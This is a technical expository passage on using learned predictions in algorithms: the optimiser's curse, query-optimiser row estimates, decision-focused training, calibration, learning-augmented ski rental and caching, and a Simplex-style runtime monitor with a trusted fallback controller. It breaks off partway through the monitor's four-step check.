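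Small errors add little travel time when averaged over many trips. Suppose the first of two routes is anywhere from 20 minutes faster to 20 minutes slower than the second, with every difference equally likely, and the model always underestimates the first route's time by 4 minutes but predicts the second's correctly. The planner then chooses wrongly only when the first route is slower by less than 4 minutes. This happens on 10% of trips and loses 2 minutes on average, for an average regret of 0.2 minutes per trip. Halving the error to 2 minutes cuts the average regret to a quarter, or 0.05 minutes per trip, because the planner chooses wrongly on only 5% of trips and loses an average of 1 minute on each.

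*The Curvature of Regret in Contextual Linear Optimization* (Ziliaskopoulos, Vinel and Smith, 2026) proves that this square law holds for linear programs in general if the errors are small and the true costs vary smoothly. In the paper's simulations, regret grew as the error raised to a power between 1.98 and 2.02, and the law became less accurate as the errors grew. Liu concludes from the same geometry that a firm should collect extra data where its options are nearly equal, because better predictions elsewhere do not change the choice.

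### The optimiser's curse

An option can look best because it is good or because the model overestimates it. An algorithm that picks the best-looking option therefore tends to pick overestimated ones. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the chosen option turns out worse than predicted on average, even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero.

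Suppose ten routes all take 30 minutes, and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and a standard deviation of 5 minutes. The shortest of the ten predictions averages about 22.3 minutes, but the van still takes 30. With a hundred such routes, the shortest prediction averages about 17.5 minutes, so adding options makes the predicted time for the chosen route less accurate without making the trip faster.

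So far the curse has only made the courier break a promise, because all the routes are equally good. That changes if we add a route that takes 25 minutes and that the model predicts exactly. Each of the other ten has a 16% chance of a prediction below 25 minutes, and the chance that none of them gets one is about 18%. The planner therefore passes over the best route about 82% of the time, which adds 5 minutes to the trip each time.

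The general proof needs only two comparisons. Let k be the route with the shortest predicted time and m the route with the shortest true time, and write p for predicted and t for true times. Then

pₖ − tₖ ≤ pₘ − tₖ ≤ pₘ − tₘ.

The first step holds because the planner chose k for having the shortest predicted time, and the second because m is actually the fastest route. The prediction for m is unbiased, so the right side averages zero. The left side therefore averages zero or less, which means the chosen route takes at least as long as predicted, on average.

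The optimizer's curse can persist even when the algorithm nearly always chooses correctly. Smith and Winkler simulated three options whose estimates had errors with a standard deviation of 1. When all three had the same true value, the chosen option fell short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. When the true values were 2 apart, the algorithm chose the best option 92% of the time, but the average shortfall was still 0.21. The original paper reported a much faster decline, to 0.05, because of a simulation error. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives the corrected figure.

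#### Shrinkage and its limits

The standard remedy is to move each prediction towards a typical value, and to move noisy predictions further. Suppose true times vary normally around a mean m with standard deviation τ, and the model's errors have standard deviation σ. The best estimate for a route with prediction p is then

m + τ²/(τ² + σ²) × (p − m).

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), an essay on Smith and Winkler's paper, proves that choosing by such estimates removes the average disappointment and gives decisions at least as good on average. The proof assumes the firm knows the true mean and spread. In the example, m is 30 and σ is 5 for the ten noisy routes. Their true times do not vary, so the correct τ is 0. The 25-minute route has no error, so its prediction stays at 25. The table shows the effect of assuming too large a spread.

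| Assumed spread τ | Weight on the prediction | Average of the shortest noisy estimate | How often the planner passes over the 25-minute route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 0 | 30.0 minutes | Never |
| 2.5 minutes | 0.2 | 28.5 minutes | Almost never |
| 5 minutes | 0.5 | 26.2 minutes | 21% |
| 10 minutes | 0.8 | 23.8 minutes | 67% |
| No shrinkage | 1 | 22.3 minutes | 82% |

A firm can estimate the spread τ from its own predictions, whose variance should be about τ² + σ². If that variance is no larger than σ², the variance of the errors alone, τ is close to zero. With only ten routes, the estimate is rough.

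Shrinkage also requires knowing which predictions are noisy. If the courier moves all eleven predictions towards 30 by the same factor, their order stays the same, so the planner makes the same mistake and only the promised time improves. Shrinkage can also hide a route that is unusually fast. Suppose a new tunnel cuts one trip to 15 minutes and the model correctly predicts this, but the firm treats the prediction as noisy. With an assumed spread of 2.5 minutes, the estimate becomes 27 minutes, and the planner chooses the 25-minute route.

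Companies have the same problem with online experiments, because the product changes they choose to launch tend to be those whose results overstate the true effect. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this bias. An earlier paper by Mudd and four co-authors (2025) gives each experiment its own shrinkage factor, so that the result depends less on the assumed spread.

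#### Savings that exist only in the model

The curse can also make a new system look better than it is. Suppose the courier estimates a new planner's savings by adding up the predicted times of the routes the planner chooses. Those are the predictions most likely to be too short. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* suggests choosing routes with one set of estimates and evaluating them with a second, independent set. This removes the bias as long as the second set is unbiased.

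Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) argue in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* that this condition often fails. They simulated a programme that assigns refugees to cities, in which no assignment could produce higher employment than a random one. They then applied a published method that predicts each person's chance of a job in each city, optimises the assignment, and evaluates it with predicted outcomes. The estimated gain in employment was around 60%. Published estimates for real refugees range from 22% to 75%. Splitting the data did not solve the problem, because two models of the same type can share a bias even if they are trained on data from different people.

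Bastani and colleagues also found 55 papers from ten years of the journal *Management Science* that estimated a model, optimised a decision with it and reported the improvement. All but two evaluated the decision with a model, and 35 used the same model that had produced it. This kind of evaluation could have shown the reported gains whether or not they were real. One of the refugee research teams has since begun to estimate its gains from real outcomes, and Bastani and colleagues call the preliminary results promising. The courier can measure its gains this way more easily, by assigning vans at random to the old and new planners and comparing their arrival times.

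### Row counts in databases

Database researchers have measured the effects of prediction errors more thoroughly than most, because they can count the true number of rows and time the plans that a query optimiser chooses. *How Good Are Query Optimizers, Really?* (Leis, Gubichev and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Join Order Benchmark (JOB), a set of 113 queries about a real film database. Each query has between 3 and 16 joins, which match rows from one table with rows from another. JOB is still widely used.

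They measured each estimate by its *q-error*, the factor by which it differs from the true count. If a step really produces 100 rows, estimates of 10 and 1,000 both have a q-error of 10. For conditions on a single table, the median q-error was close to the perfect value of 1. Estimates for joins were much worse. In PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, 16% of the estimates were off by a factor of 10 or more after one join, 32% after two and 52% after three. The best of the commercial systems did only somewhat better, with 15%, 25% and 36%.

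These were traditional estimators, which rely on stored statistics and samples and usually treat separate facts as unrelated. Suppose the courier has a million parcels, of which 1% are late and 1% go to a mountain district. Multiplying the two shares gives an estimate of 100 late parcels in the mountains. If snow caused most of the delays, the true number could be 5,000. The optimiser then uses the estimate of 100 to estimate the size of the next join. If three joins each add a fivefold underestimate, the last estimate is 125 times too low.

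To measure how much such errors slow queries down, Leis and colleagues had PostgreSQL plan each query twice, once with estimated counts and once with true ones, and timed both plans. With PostgreSQL's own estimates, about 40% of queries ran about as fast as they did with true counts, or faster, and another 25% took less than twice as long. But about 5% took 10 to 100 times as long, and another 5% took more than 100 times as long.

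Leis and colleagues then eliminated most of the slowdown caused by bad estimates without improving the estimates themselves. They turned off a join method that compares every row of one table with every row of another. That method saves very little time when the estimate is right and can take hours when the estimate is far too low. They also let the database enlarge an internal table while a query runs, instead of fixing its size from the estimate. Fewer than 4% of queries then took more than twice as long as they did with true counts. When they added indexes, the share rose to 40%. Indexes usually make queries faster overall, but they also give the optimiser more plans to choose from, and so more chances to choose a bad one.

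Correcting one error can make results worse if it was cancelling another. When Leis and colleagues replaced one of PostgreSQL's statistics with its exact value, the row estimates became even lower. *SSCard* (2025), which tests a learned estimator for text searches, describes a query that got a worse plan after PostgreSQL received the true count for one condition. PostgreSQL still underestimated a join elsewhere in the query, so applying the corrected condition seemed to require more work by comparison. PostgreSQL therefore applied it too late and processed many unnecessary rows.

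#### What learned estimators have achieved

Learned estimators can capture connections between columns that the traditional formulas miss. Wang, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Are We Ready For Learned Cardinality Estimation?*, tested seven of them and found them more accurate than traditional methods. But the learned estimators were slow to train and run, hard to tune and explain, and worked poorly when the data changed often. Some of their answers were also illogical, like predicting more late parcels for Monday than for the whole week. The paper concluded that learned estimators were not ready for real databases.

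Five years later, industry had still not widely adopted them, as Leis, Gubichev and colleagues (2025) report in *Still Asking*. They note that users rarely notice when a query gets faster but quickly complain when one gets slower, so a method that helps on average can still be unacceptable. They also warn that JOB is small enough for researchers to fit their methods to it by accident.

Recent tests measure running times as well as estimation errors, and a larger error often doesn't mean a slower query. In *When Does q-error Predict Plan Regret?*, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026) studied four learned estimators on queries about data from question-and-answer websites. The median q-error ranged from 2 for the best estimator to about 100,000 for the worst. They defined regret as the cost of the chosen plan divided by that of the best plan. Across queries, the rank correlation between q-error and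 regret was only 0.05, where 1 would mean identical rankings. With real PostgreSQL running times, it was −0.16. One query took 32.6 seconds instead of 1.3.

A better predictor was how much slower a randomly chosen plan would be, which had a correlation of 0.54 with regret and 0.42 with regret measured by running time. This makes sense because very large errors make the optimiser's choice almost random. When Mandarapu and Kunkunuru simulated small errors, regret depended mainly on how close the query was to the point where another plan becomes the better choice. Their preprint comes from a small company and compares different queries, so a more accurate estimator could still do better than a less accurate one on the same query.

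Total running times in two other papers vary just as widely. *Bespoke-Card* (2026) generates an estimator for one set of queries and tests it on JOB and JOB-Complex, a harder version with joins on text columns. *LEARNT* (2026) compares three estimators for text searches on 57 JOB queries.

| Estimator and test | With PostgreSQL's estimates | With the new estimates | With true counts |
|---|---|---|---|
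| Bespoke-Card, JOB | 202 s | 135 s | More than 104 s |
| Bespoke-Card, JOB-Complex | 611 s | 196 s | 142 s |
| LEARNT, 57 text queries | 1,206 s | 1,107 s | Not given |
| SSCard, same 57 queries | 1,206 s | 1,182 s | Not given |
| CLIQUE, same 57 queries | 1,206 s | 3,192 s | Not given |

CLIQUE, a learned estimator, made 9 queries faster and 48 slower, some drastically. SSCard slowed 49 queries but still slightly reduced the total running time, because the few it sped up were long. A few queries often account for most of the total. In *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Re-optimization* (2019), 20 badly planned queries doubled the total running time of JOB's 113 queries. Bespoke-Card's results are impressive, but its developers ran the test themselves and built each estimator for the queries in it, so the results are weak evidence of how it would perform on a database whose queries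 keep changing.

Leis and colleagues' retrospective also describes a project at IBM that fed measured row counts back into the optimiser. The optimiser then had accurate counts for plans it had already run, but it underestimated the counts for some untried plans and so switched to those. Engineers called this "fleeing from knowledge to ignorance". This is another example of the optimiser's curse, and the measured plan corresponds to the courier's 25-minute route. Leis and colleagues suspect that many learned optimisers have the same problem.

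### Training on the cost of the decision

Engineers build most systems in two stages. They first train a model to make accurate predictions, then give those predictions to the algorithm. *Decision-focused learning* instead trains the model to reduce regret.

Liu gives an example with two routes. The first always has a cost of 1. The cost of the second falls along a curve as x increases, where x measures some condition such as the weather. The second route has the lower cost only when x is above about 1. A straight line fitted for accuracy follows the curve well overall but crosses the cost of 1 at about x = 4, so the planner picks the worse route whenever x is between about 1 and 4. A less accurate line that crosses at the right place gives nearly perfect decisions. A straight line cannot match the curve everywhere, so the decision determines where it should be accurate.

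Training on regret directly is difficult. Training proceeds by small changes to the parameters, and a slight change in a predicted time rarely changes the route. The regret therefore stays the same for almost every small change and then jumps. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, call regret the SPO loss, after their title, and replace it during training with a smoother function, the SPO+ loss:

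SPO+(ĉ, c) = max over w of [c(w) − 2ĉ(w)] + 2ĉ(w\*) − c(w\*),

where w\* is the truly best decision and the maximum covers all possible decisions. With only two routes this reduces to something simple. Let g be the true time of the slower route minus that of the faster one, and ĝ the same difference in the predicted times. Then SPO+ is g − 2ĝ, or zero if that is negative.

| Predictions for the 20- and 22-minute routes | Sum of squared errors | Regret | SPO+ loss |
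|---|---|---|---|
| 22 and 21 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 20 and 19.9 | 4.41 | 2 | 2.2 |
| 20 and 20.5 | 2.25 | 0 | 1 |
| 40 and 42 | 800 | 0 | 0 |

The regret is the same in the first two rows, so training on it does not favor the second row's predictions. SPO+ falls from 4 to 2.2 because those predictions are closer to giving the right choice. It reaches zero once the predicted difference is at least half the true one, and it is never less than the regret.

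For a whole road map, each training step finds the best route for the adjusted times 2ĉ − c, where ĉ is a road's predicted time and c is its true time. It then lowers the predicted times on the truly best route and raises them on the route it has just found, leaving roads on both routes unchanged. If a prediction is less than half the true time, the adjusted time is negative, so Dijkstra's algorithm may return the wrong route even though every true and predicted time is positive.

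Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that, under mild conditions, minimising SPO+ leads to minimal regret given enough data. *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method* (Grigas, 2021) also bounds the regret for a finite amount of data. Calibration here means a link between SPO+ and regret, not the accuracy of predicted probabilities.

The method needs a lot of computation because the training program has to run the solver for every case on each pass through the data. With 100,000 past trips and 50 passes, the courier would need five million route calculations. Training on decision quality can also be unstable. Jeon, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning*, attribute this to a loss that is flat in some places and very steep in others. They let ordinary prediction error guide the training at first, then gradually reduce its influence,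 and report lower regret and steadier training. *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* (2026) instead starts from the ordinary error and filters out the parts that cannot affect the decision.

#### When two stages are enough

Two-stage training often does as well as training on regret, and sometimes better. If the objective is a sum of the unknown times, as total travel time is, the best decision depends only on the average of each time given the model's inputs. Training on squared error estimates this average. If the model is flexible enough to represent the true pattern, two-stage training usually needs less data to reach low regret, according to the theoretical work that Liu reviews. This is because a regret figure discards most of the information in a recorded travel time.

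Decision-focused training helps most when the model cannot fit the true pattern, as with Liu's straight line. Elmachtoub and Grigas found this in their experiments on shortest paths and investment portfolios. A courier with plenty of data and a flexible model should therefore try two-stage training first, and compare the two methods by regret on trips that neither was trained on. The firm may also need accurate times for other purposes, such as telling customers when to expect a parcel. Predictions of 40 and 42 minutes have zero SPO+ loss, but they are too inaccurate for that use.

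Knowing what decision a prediction will inform can also help without changing how the model is trained. Ziliaskopoulos and colleagues used California electricity prices to simulate deciding when to charge a battery and when to sell its power. They could generate only a fixed number of price scenarios, so they used most of them on cases where uncertainty could change the decision. Regret was 30.8% lower than when they divided the scenarios evenly.

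When the cost is not a simple sum, even a perfectly accurate average can be the wrong thing to predict. Suppose the courier reserves van space for tomorrow's parcels. Each space costs €2, and each parcel without a space costs the firm €10. Another space is worth reserving if the chance of needing it is above 20%, so the firm should reserve enough for the 80th percentile of demand, the number of parcels that demand stays below on 80% of days. Liu describes this type of problem and recommends predicting the percentile directly. For more complicated problems, there may be no single number that leads to the best decision, and the algorithm then needs the full range of possible outcomes with their probabilities.

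### Calibrating predictions

Poor calibration can lead to bad decisions when an algorithm uses predicted probabilities to compare possible losses. Suppose a van loses 12 minutes if it tries a bridge and finds it closed, while a detour always adds 4 minutes. Trying the bridge is better if the chance of closure is below one third. The model predicts 25%, so the planner sends the van to the bridge. If the bridge is closed on 40% of such days, the van loses 4.8 minutes on average instead of the 4 it would lose on the detour.

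To correct this, an engineer holds back some past cases from training and compares the predictions with what happened. The simplest method groups these cases by similar scores and replaces each score with the observed frequency in its group. If the bridge was closed in 400 of 1,000 cases with scores near 25%, those scores become 40%. With only 25 cases, that frequency would have a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

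*Platt scaling* needs fewer cases because it fits a single S-shaped curve with two parameters to all the scores, but the true relationship may have a different shape. *Isotonic regression* fits a step function that never decreases, which can follow almost any rising pattern but needs more data. None of these methods gives the model new information. Platt scaling and isotonic regression also don't normally reverse the order of two scores, so they are little use to an algorithm that only picks the option with the highest score.

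Predicted times can be calibrated too, meaning that roads predicted to take 8 minutes do take 8 minutes on average. This differs from being unbiased, which means that the average prediction for roads that truly take 8 minutes is 8. In the optimiser's curse example, the predictions were unbiased but not calibrated, since a route predicted to take 22 minutes still took 30. Shrinkage with the correct mean and spread turns unbiased predictions into calibrated ones, and so removes the curse.

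The result holds only for cases like those in the calibration data. Past trips cover only the routes drivers took, and a new planner may choose others. Bastani and colleagues cite this shift as one reason a model can be accurate and well calibrated on historical data and still predict gains that do not exist.

### Passing intervals to a cautious planner

A model can also give the algorithm a *prediction interval*, a range that should contain the true value in, for example, 90% of cases. A common way to make one is *split conformal prediction*. The engineer takes 99 past trips that the model did not train on and sorts their errors by size, ignoring the sign. If the 90th smallest error is 6 minutes, the interval for a new trip is the prediction plus or minus 6 minutes. It has at least a 90% chance of containing the true time, whatever the model, provided the new trip comes from the same conditions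 as the old ones. A snowstorm breaks that condition. The basic method also gives every interval the same width, which is too wide for quiet roads and too narrow for busy ones. Dividing each error by the usual error for that kind of road partly corrects this.

A *robust optimiser* uses the intervals to choose the decision with the best worst case. Suppose the model predicts 20 minutes by motorway, with an interval from 16 to 35, and 23 minutes through the city, with an interval from 21 to 26. An ordinary planner chooses the motorway, but a robust one chooses the city because its worst case is 26 minutes rather than 35. If every road has its own interval, the worst case for a route is the sum of its roads' upper limits, so the courier can run Dijkstra's algorithm on those limits.

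Assuming that every road will reach its upper limit is often too cautious, because 20 roads are rarely all at their slowest at once. A common compromise is to assume that only a few roads, perhaps three, will reach their limits. The planner can then find the best route by running an ordinary shortest-path algorithm several times with adjusted travel times.

The optimiser's curse affects intervals as well. In the earlier example, ten routes all take 30 minutes. Suppose each has an upper limit that holds 90% of the time, and the planner chooses the route with the lowest limit. Because the routes all take the same time, that limit is too low whenever any of the ten is, so it holds only 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of the time. To be about 90% sure of the chosen route, the firm needs limits that each hold 99% of the time, which means adding 11.6 minutes to each prediction instead of 6.4.

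Researchers have begun to combine these methods with decision-focused training. *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* (2026) brings the SPO+ loss into robust optimisation. *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) keeps one number per road, so the planner runs as fast as before, but trains the model to minimise the average regret of the worst cases rather than of all cases. This could suit a system like Singer and colleagues' in Seoul, where a few trips lost far more time than the average one, though reducing those rare delays may well add a little time to ordinary trips.

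## Limiting the damage when the learned part is wrong

Better calibration and cautious planning reduce the average harm from prediction errors, but a model can still be badly wrong on a particular day. Designers can limit the damage in two main ways. They can hedge, writing the classical algorithm so that it uses a prediction but keeps losses within a proven limit if the prediction is false. Or they can leave the learned component in charge and add a runtime monitor that hands control to a simpler, trusted fallback while there is still time to prevent harm. Hedging suits losses that build up gradually, such as money or waiting time, while a monitor suits machines that must never do certain things, such as hit a pedestrian.

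### Hedging against a bad prediction

Theorists usually explain hedging with the *ski-rental problem*. A skier can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for 10, and does not know how long the season will last. The lowest possible cost is the number of skiing days or 10, whichever is less. The courier has the same problem when a van reaches a closed level crossing. The driver can wait or turn back for a detour that adds 10 minutes, and does not know when the barrier will open.

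A model can predict the length of the season. Theorists then compare an algorithm's cost with the optimum, which is the lowest cost for somebody who knew the future:

- *Consistency* is the highest ratio of cost to optimum when the prediction is right.
- *Robustness* is the highest ratio when the prediction can be anything at all.
- *Smoothness* describes how the ratio grows with the prediction error.

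Despite the names, lower numbers for consistency and robustness are better, and 1 is perfect.

A skier who trusts the model blindly buys on the first day if it predicts at least 10 days, and otherwise rents all season. This has a consistency of 1 but no robustness. If the model predicts 5 days and the season lasts 100, the skier pays 100 instead of 10, and the ratio rises further in a longer season. A skier who ignores the model does best to rent for nine days and buy on the tenth. This skier never pays more than 19 when the best choice would have cost 10. With higher purchase prices the worst ratio approaches 2, and no deterministic rule without predictions can guarantee a lower one.

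#### A rule with a trust parameter

*Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024; a corrected version of a 2018 conference paper) gives a rule between these two. Its parameter λ is between 0 and 1, and a smaller λ means more trust in the prediction. Let b be the price of the skis. If the model predicts at least b days, the skier buys at the start of day λb. Otherwise the skier buys at the start of day b/λ, if the season lasts that long. Both days are rounded up to whole numbers.

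With b = 10 and λ = 0.5, these are days 5 and 20. If the model predicts a long season, the skier rents for four days and then buys, paying 14. The optimum is 10 if the prediction is right, but 5 if skiing stops on day 5. If the model predicts a short season and is right, the skier rents throughout, which is optimal. If the season instead reaches day 20, the skier rents for 19 days and then buys, paying 29 when the optimum is 10.

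| Prediction | Actual season | Optimum | Blind trust | No prediction | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 30 days | 10 | 10 | 19 | 14 |
| Long | 5 days | 5 | 10 | 5 | 14 |
| Long | 1 day | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Short | 5 days | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Short | 20 days | 10 | 20 | 19 | 29 |
| Short | 100 days | 10 | 100 | 19 | 29 |

The hedge costs more than either of the simpler rules in the second and fifth rows. But it costs 5 less than ignoring the model in the first row, and it limits the loss in the last row, where the loss from blindly trusting the model has no limit.

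The general bounds come from the same cases. After a long prediction, the skier pays at most λb in rent and b for the skis, or (1 + λ)b in total. If the prediction is right, the optimum is b, so the ratio is at most 1 + λ. If it is wrong, the worst time for the season to end is the day of the purchase. The optimum is then at least λb, and the ratio is at most

(1 + λ)b / (λb) = 1 + 1/λ.

After a wrong prediction of a short season, the skier pays at most b/λ in rent and b for the skis. The optimal cost is b, so the ratio is again at most 1 + 1/λ. For λ = 0.5, the bounds are 1.5 and 3. The ratios in the example are slightly lower, 1.4 and 2.9, because the skier pays no rent on the day of the purchase.

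Kumar and colleagues also prove a smoothness bound. If η is the error in days, the ratio is at most 1 + λ + η/((1 − λ) × optimum). If λ is 0.5, the model predicts 12 days and the season lasts 8, the bound is 1.5 + 4/(0.5 × 8) = 2.5. The skier pays 14 when the optimum is 8, a ratio of 1.75. Following the prediction blindly is also smooth, since it never costs more than the optimum plus the error. But smoothness alone does not limit the loss, because the error can be arbitrarily large.

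#### Choosing how much to trust

Setting λ to 0.2 improves the consistency to 1.2 but worsens the robustness to 6. Zhao and colleagues report that when the purchase price is large, no deterministic rule can improve one of these numbers without worsening the other. They also stress that the designer must choose λ before knowing the error.

Choosing the purchase day at random, with suitable probabilities, gives a better trade-off. For a worst case of about 3, the consistency falls from 1.5 to about 1.22 if the skis are expensive, although the 3 and the 1.22 are then averages over the random choice. Tossing a coin between blind trust and the cautious rule does not limit the loss. In the 100-day season it would cost (100 + 19)/2 = 59.5 on average, and this average would keep growing with the length of the season.

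A computer can sometimes hedge against bad predictions by running two algorithms at once. Suppose it has to finish a set of jobs with the lowest total completion time. Running the shortest job first is optimal, but only a model's guesses of the lengths are available. Round-robin, which gives every unfinished job an equal share of the machine, uses no guesses, and its total is never more than twice the optimum. Kumar and colleagues give half the machine's time to round-robin and half to the job with the shortest predicted length. The total is then at most 1.5 times the optimum if the guesses are right and 4 times if they are useless. That worst case is twice as bad as round-robin's because round-robin runs at half speed. But in their simulation with 50 jobs, the combination did no worse than round-robin even when the errors were very large.

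In their ski-rental simulation, the purchase price was 100 and seasons lasted 1 to 400 days. The rule with λ = 0.5 had a lower average ratio than the best random rule without predictions, as long as the typical error was below about 200 days. Both simulations used invented data with normally distributed errors, and the errors of real models may be distributed differently.

### Predictions that carry their own uncertainty

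A single λ sets the same level of trust for every prediction, although many models can indicate which of their predictions are doubtful. *Algorithms with Calibrated Machine Learning Predictions* (Shen, Vitercik and Wikum, 2025) uses a model that outputs the probability v that the season will last longer than b days. If the model is calibrated, this probability can replace λ.

Suppose the skier rents for k days, with k less than b, and then buys. In a long season the ratio is 1 + k/b, and in a short one it is at most 1 + b/k. The average ratio is therefore at most

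1 + v × k/b + (1 − v) × b/k.

This is lowest at k = b√((1 − v)/v). With b = 10 and v = 0.9, the skier rents for 3.3 days (the paper allows fractions of a day), and the average ratio is at most 1.6. Renting for the full 10 days would give a limit of 1.9. For probabilities up to 0.8, renting for 10 days gives the lower limit, 1 + v. The average ratio therefore never exceeds 1.8, and Shen and colleagues prove that no other deterministic rule can guarantee a lower average ratio for calibrated predictions in general.

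The 1.8 is an average over many seasons, so the ratio in a single season can be higher. A perfectly calibrated model can output a probability very close to 1, and the skier then buys almost at once, which is very costly in the rare short season. Shen and colleagues therefore let the designer assume some calibration error, which delays the purchase. With an assumed error of 0.05, the worst ratio in any single season is about 5.6.

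A probability can be more useful here than a prediction interval. Suppose 85% of seasons last 25 days and the rest last 5, with no advance sign of which is coming. A 90% interval has to include both lengths. Given that interval, an earlier rule from 2024 makes the skier wait the full 10 days before buying and pay 17.75 on average. A skier who is instead told that the probability of a long season is 0.85 buys after 4.2 days and pays 14.2.

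Shen and colleagues tested their rule on rides from Citi Bike, New York's bike-sharing scheme, where a rider can pay by the minute or buy a day pass. Their models used details such as the starting place, the time and the rider's age to predict whether a ride would be long enough to justify the pass. The rule often had the lowest average ratio, compared with using no prediction, the interval rule and an earlier rule for yes-or-no predictions. The choice was partly artificial, because a day pass pays off mainly over several rides and the anonymous data did not link one rider's trips.

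A model can also predict a probability for every possible season length. *Ski Rental with Distributional Predictions of Unknown Quality* (Cui and Dinitz, 2026) shows how a small error in such a prediction can ruin a plan that looks optimal. Suppose renting skis costs 1 a day, buying them costs 100, and the model predicts that half of all seasons last 30 days and half last 500. The best plan is to rent for 30 days and then buy. If the short seasons really last 31 days, the skier buys skis on the last day of every short season. The plan then costs 130 on average, while the best plan for the true lengths costs 81.

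Their remedy is to calculate the best purchase day from the prediction and then wait another √b days, which is 10 here. The skier now buys only in long seasons, and the average cost is 85.5. A second rule covers predictions that would delay the purchase for too long. Once the predicted chance of a longer season falls to 1/√b, or 10%, the skier waits 10 more days and then buys. If the season lasts that long, the prediction has probably failed. Cui and Dinitz prove that the extra cost grows in proportion to √b and to the prediction's error, and never exceeds a constant times b log b, however bad the prediction. The skier does not need to know the error in advance. In a version with a trust parameter λ, the ratio is also at most 1 + 1/λ.

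Two related papers use the same kind of prediction. *Learning-Augmented Ski Rental with Discrete Distributions* (Kang, Park and Fan, 2025) uses Bayesian updating to maintain a probability for each season length. *Robust and Consistent Ski Rental with Distributional Advice* (2026) treats the distribution as advice from an untrusted source.

### Proven limits and recorded traffic

Engineers often object that worst-case limits are too loose to guide a design, and caches are an example. A cache keeps copies of data in fast memory, and when the memory is full, it has to evict an item to make room. The best choice is the item whose next use is furthest in the future. A model can predict when each item will next be used, but a cache that always follows the predictions has no limit on its losses when they are wrong.

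*Robustifying Learning-Augmented Caching Efficiently without Compromising 1-Consistency* (2025) presents GUARD, a method that adds such a limit to several learned caches. According to Zhao and colleagues, these caches remain optimal when the predictions are right. At worst, a cache with room for k items averages 2H + 2 times as many misses (requests for items it does not hold) as the optimum, where H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(k − 1). For 1,000 items this is about 17 times the optimum, compared with about 7.5 times for the best possible guarantee without predictions. Neither figure helps an engineer much in choosing between two caches. The analysis of GUARD's running time also leaves out the time the model needs to make its predictions.

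Xia, Nixon and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-Augmented Heuristics*, did not use such ratios because they considered the arbitrary request patterns behind them rare in practice. They instead replayed recorded traffic from production systems in a simulator and looked at the worst recording. Their baseline was FIFO, which always evicts the oldest item.

The S4-FIFO cache restricts what its learned component can decide. A hand-written procedure based on FIFO queues handles every request. The model observes the traffic for a while and then chooses one of 18 fixed settings for that procedure, such as the size of each queue. Training weights each wrong choice according to how many extra misses it causes relative to FIFO, so the model learns above all to avoid the worst mistakes.

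Xia and colleagues trained the model on 4,140 recordings and tested it on another 1,035. With large caches, S4-FIFO had 0.8% more misses than FIFO on its worst recording, compared with 8.8% more for 3L-Cache, a learned cache that makes predictions about individual items. The worst increases for LRB (another learned cache) and LIRS (a hand-written method) ranged from 20% to 72%. On average, S4-FIFO avoided more misses than 3L-Cache with large caches but slightly fewer with small ones. In the simulator, 3L-Cache took 17 times as long to run.

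This is good evidence, and for most caches it is probably more useful than a ratio of 17. But even if future traffic resembles the 1,035 recordings tested, up to about 0.3% of workloads could do worse than the worst of them, at 95% confidence. The test recordings also came from the same 14 sources as the training data. A test like this should be enough if nobody can choose the traffic and a bad day only slows the system down. If an attacker can send requests, a proven limit is useful even when it is loose.

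*Prediction-Specific Design of Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) also tries to make the limits more informative by tailoring the rule to each prediction instead of relying on one guarantee for all predictions. In 10,000 simulated ski seasons per setting, its rule consistently did better than that of Kumar and colleagues with the same λ of 0.5. Zhao and colleagues warn that an algorithm with the best possible consistency and robustness may still do badly after a tiny error, so smoothness needs separate attention. For example, a currency trader who waits for a predicted peak of 1.20 dollars sells nothing if the rate stops at 1.19.

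### A monitor with a trusted fallback

Hedging is not enough for machines that could hit a pedestrian, because no ratio makes a collision acceptable. Engineers instead use the *Simplex architecture*, which Sha and colleagues devised. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) describes its three parts for a drone. An advanced controller flies well but is too complex to verify. A trusted controller flies less well but is simple enough for engineers to test exhaustively and prove safe. A monitor decides which controller flies the drone. In a hybrid system, the advanced controller contains the learned component.

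*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the trusted controller does not have to do the same job as the advanced one. In a car, the trusted controller might only brake to a stop in the lane, which is much easier to prove safe than driving across a city.

#### When to switch

The monitor's rule depends on *recoverable states*. A state is recoverable if the trusted controller, taking over now, can still prevent harm. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. The trusted controller brakes at 5 m/s², and the brakes respond half a second after the monitor's decision. The car needs

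20 × 0.5 + 20²/(2 × 5) = 10 + 40 = 50 metres.

The monitor must therefore switch at least 50 metres before the obstacle. At 30 metres the car may seem safe, but the state is no longer recoverable. Even if the monitor switches then, the car covers 10 metres before the brakes respond and hits the obstacle at about 14 m/s. A monitor that waits until the advanced controller does something visibly dangerous usually switches too late.

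The monitor also has to allow for the time between its checks. If it checks every tenth of a second, the car moves 2 metres from one check to the next, so it has to switch at the first check that finds less than 52 metres. Each check has four steps:

1. Both controllers read the sensors and compute a command.
2. The monitor works out where the advanced controller's command would take the car by the next check.
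3. If that state is recoverable, the car carries out the advanced command.
4. If not, the trusted controller takes over at once, while the present state is still recoverable.

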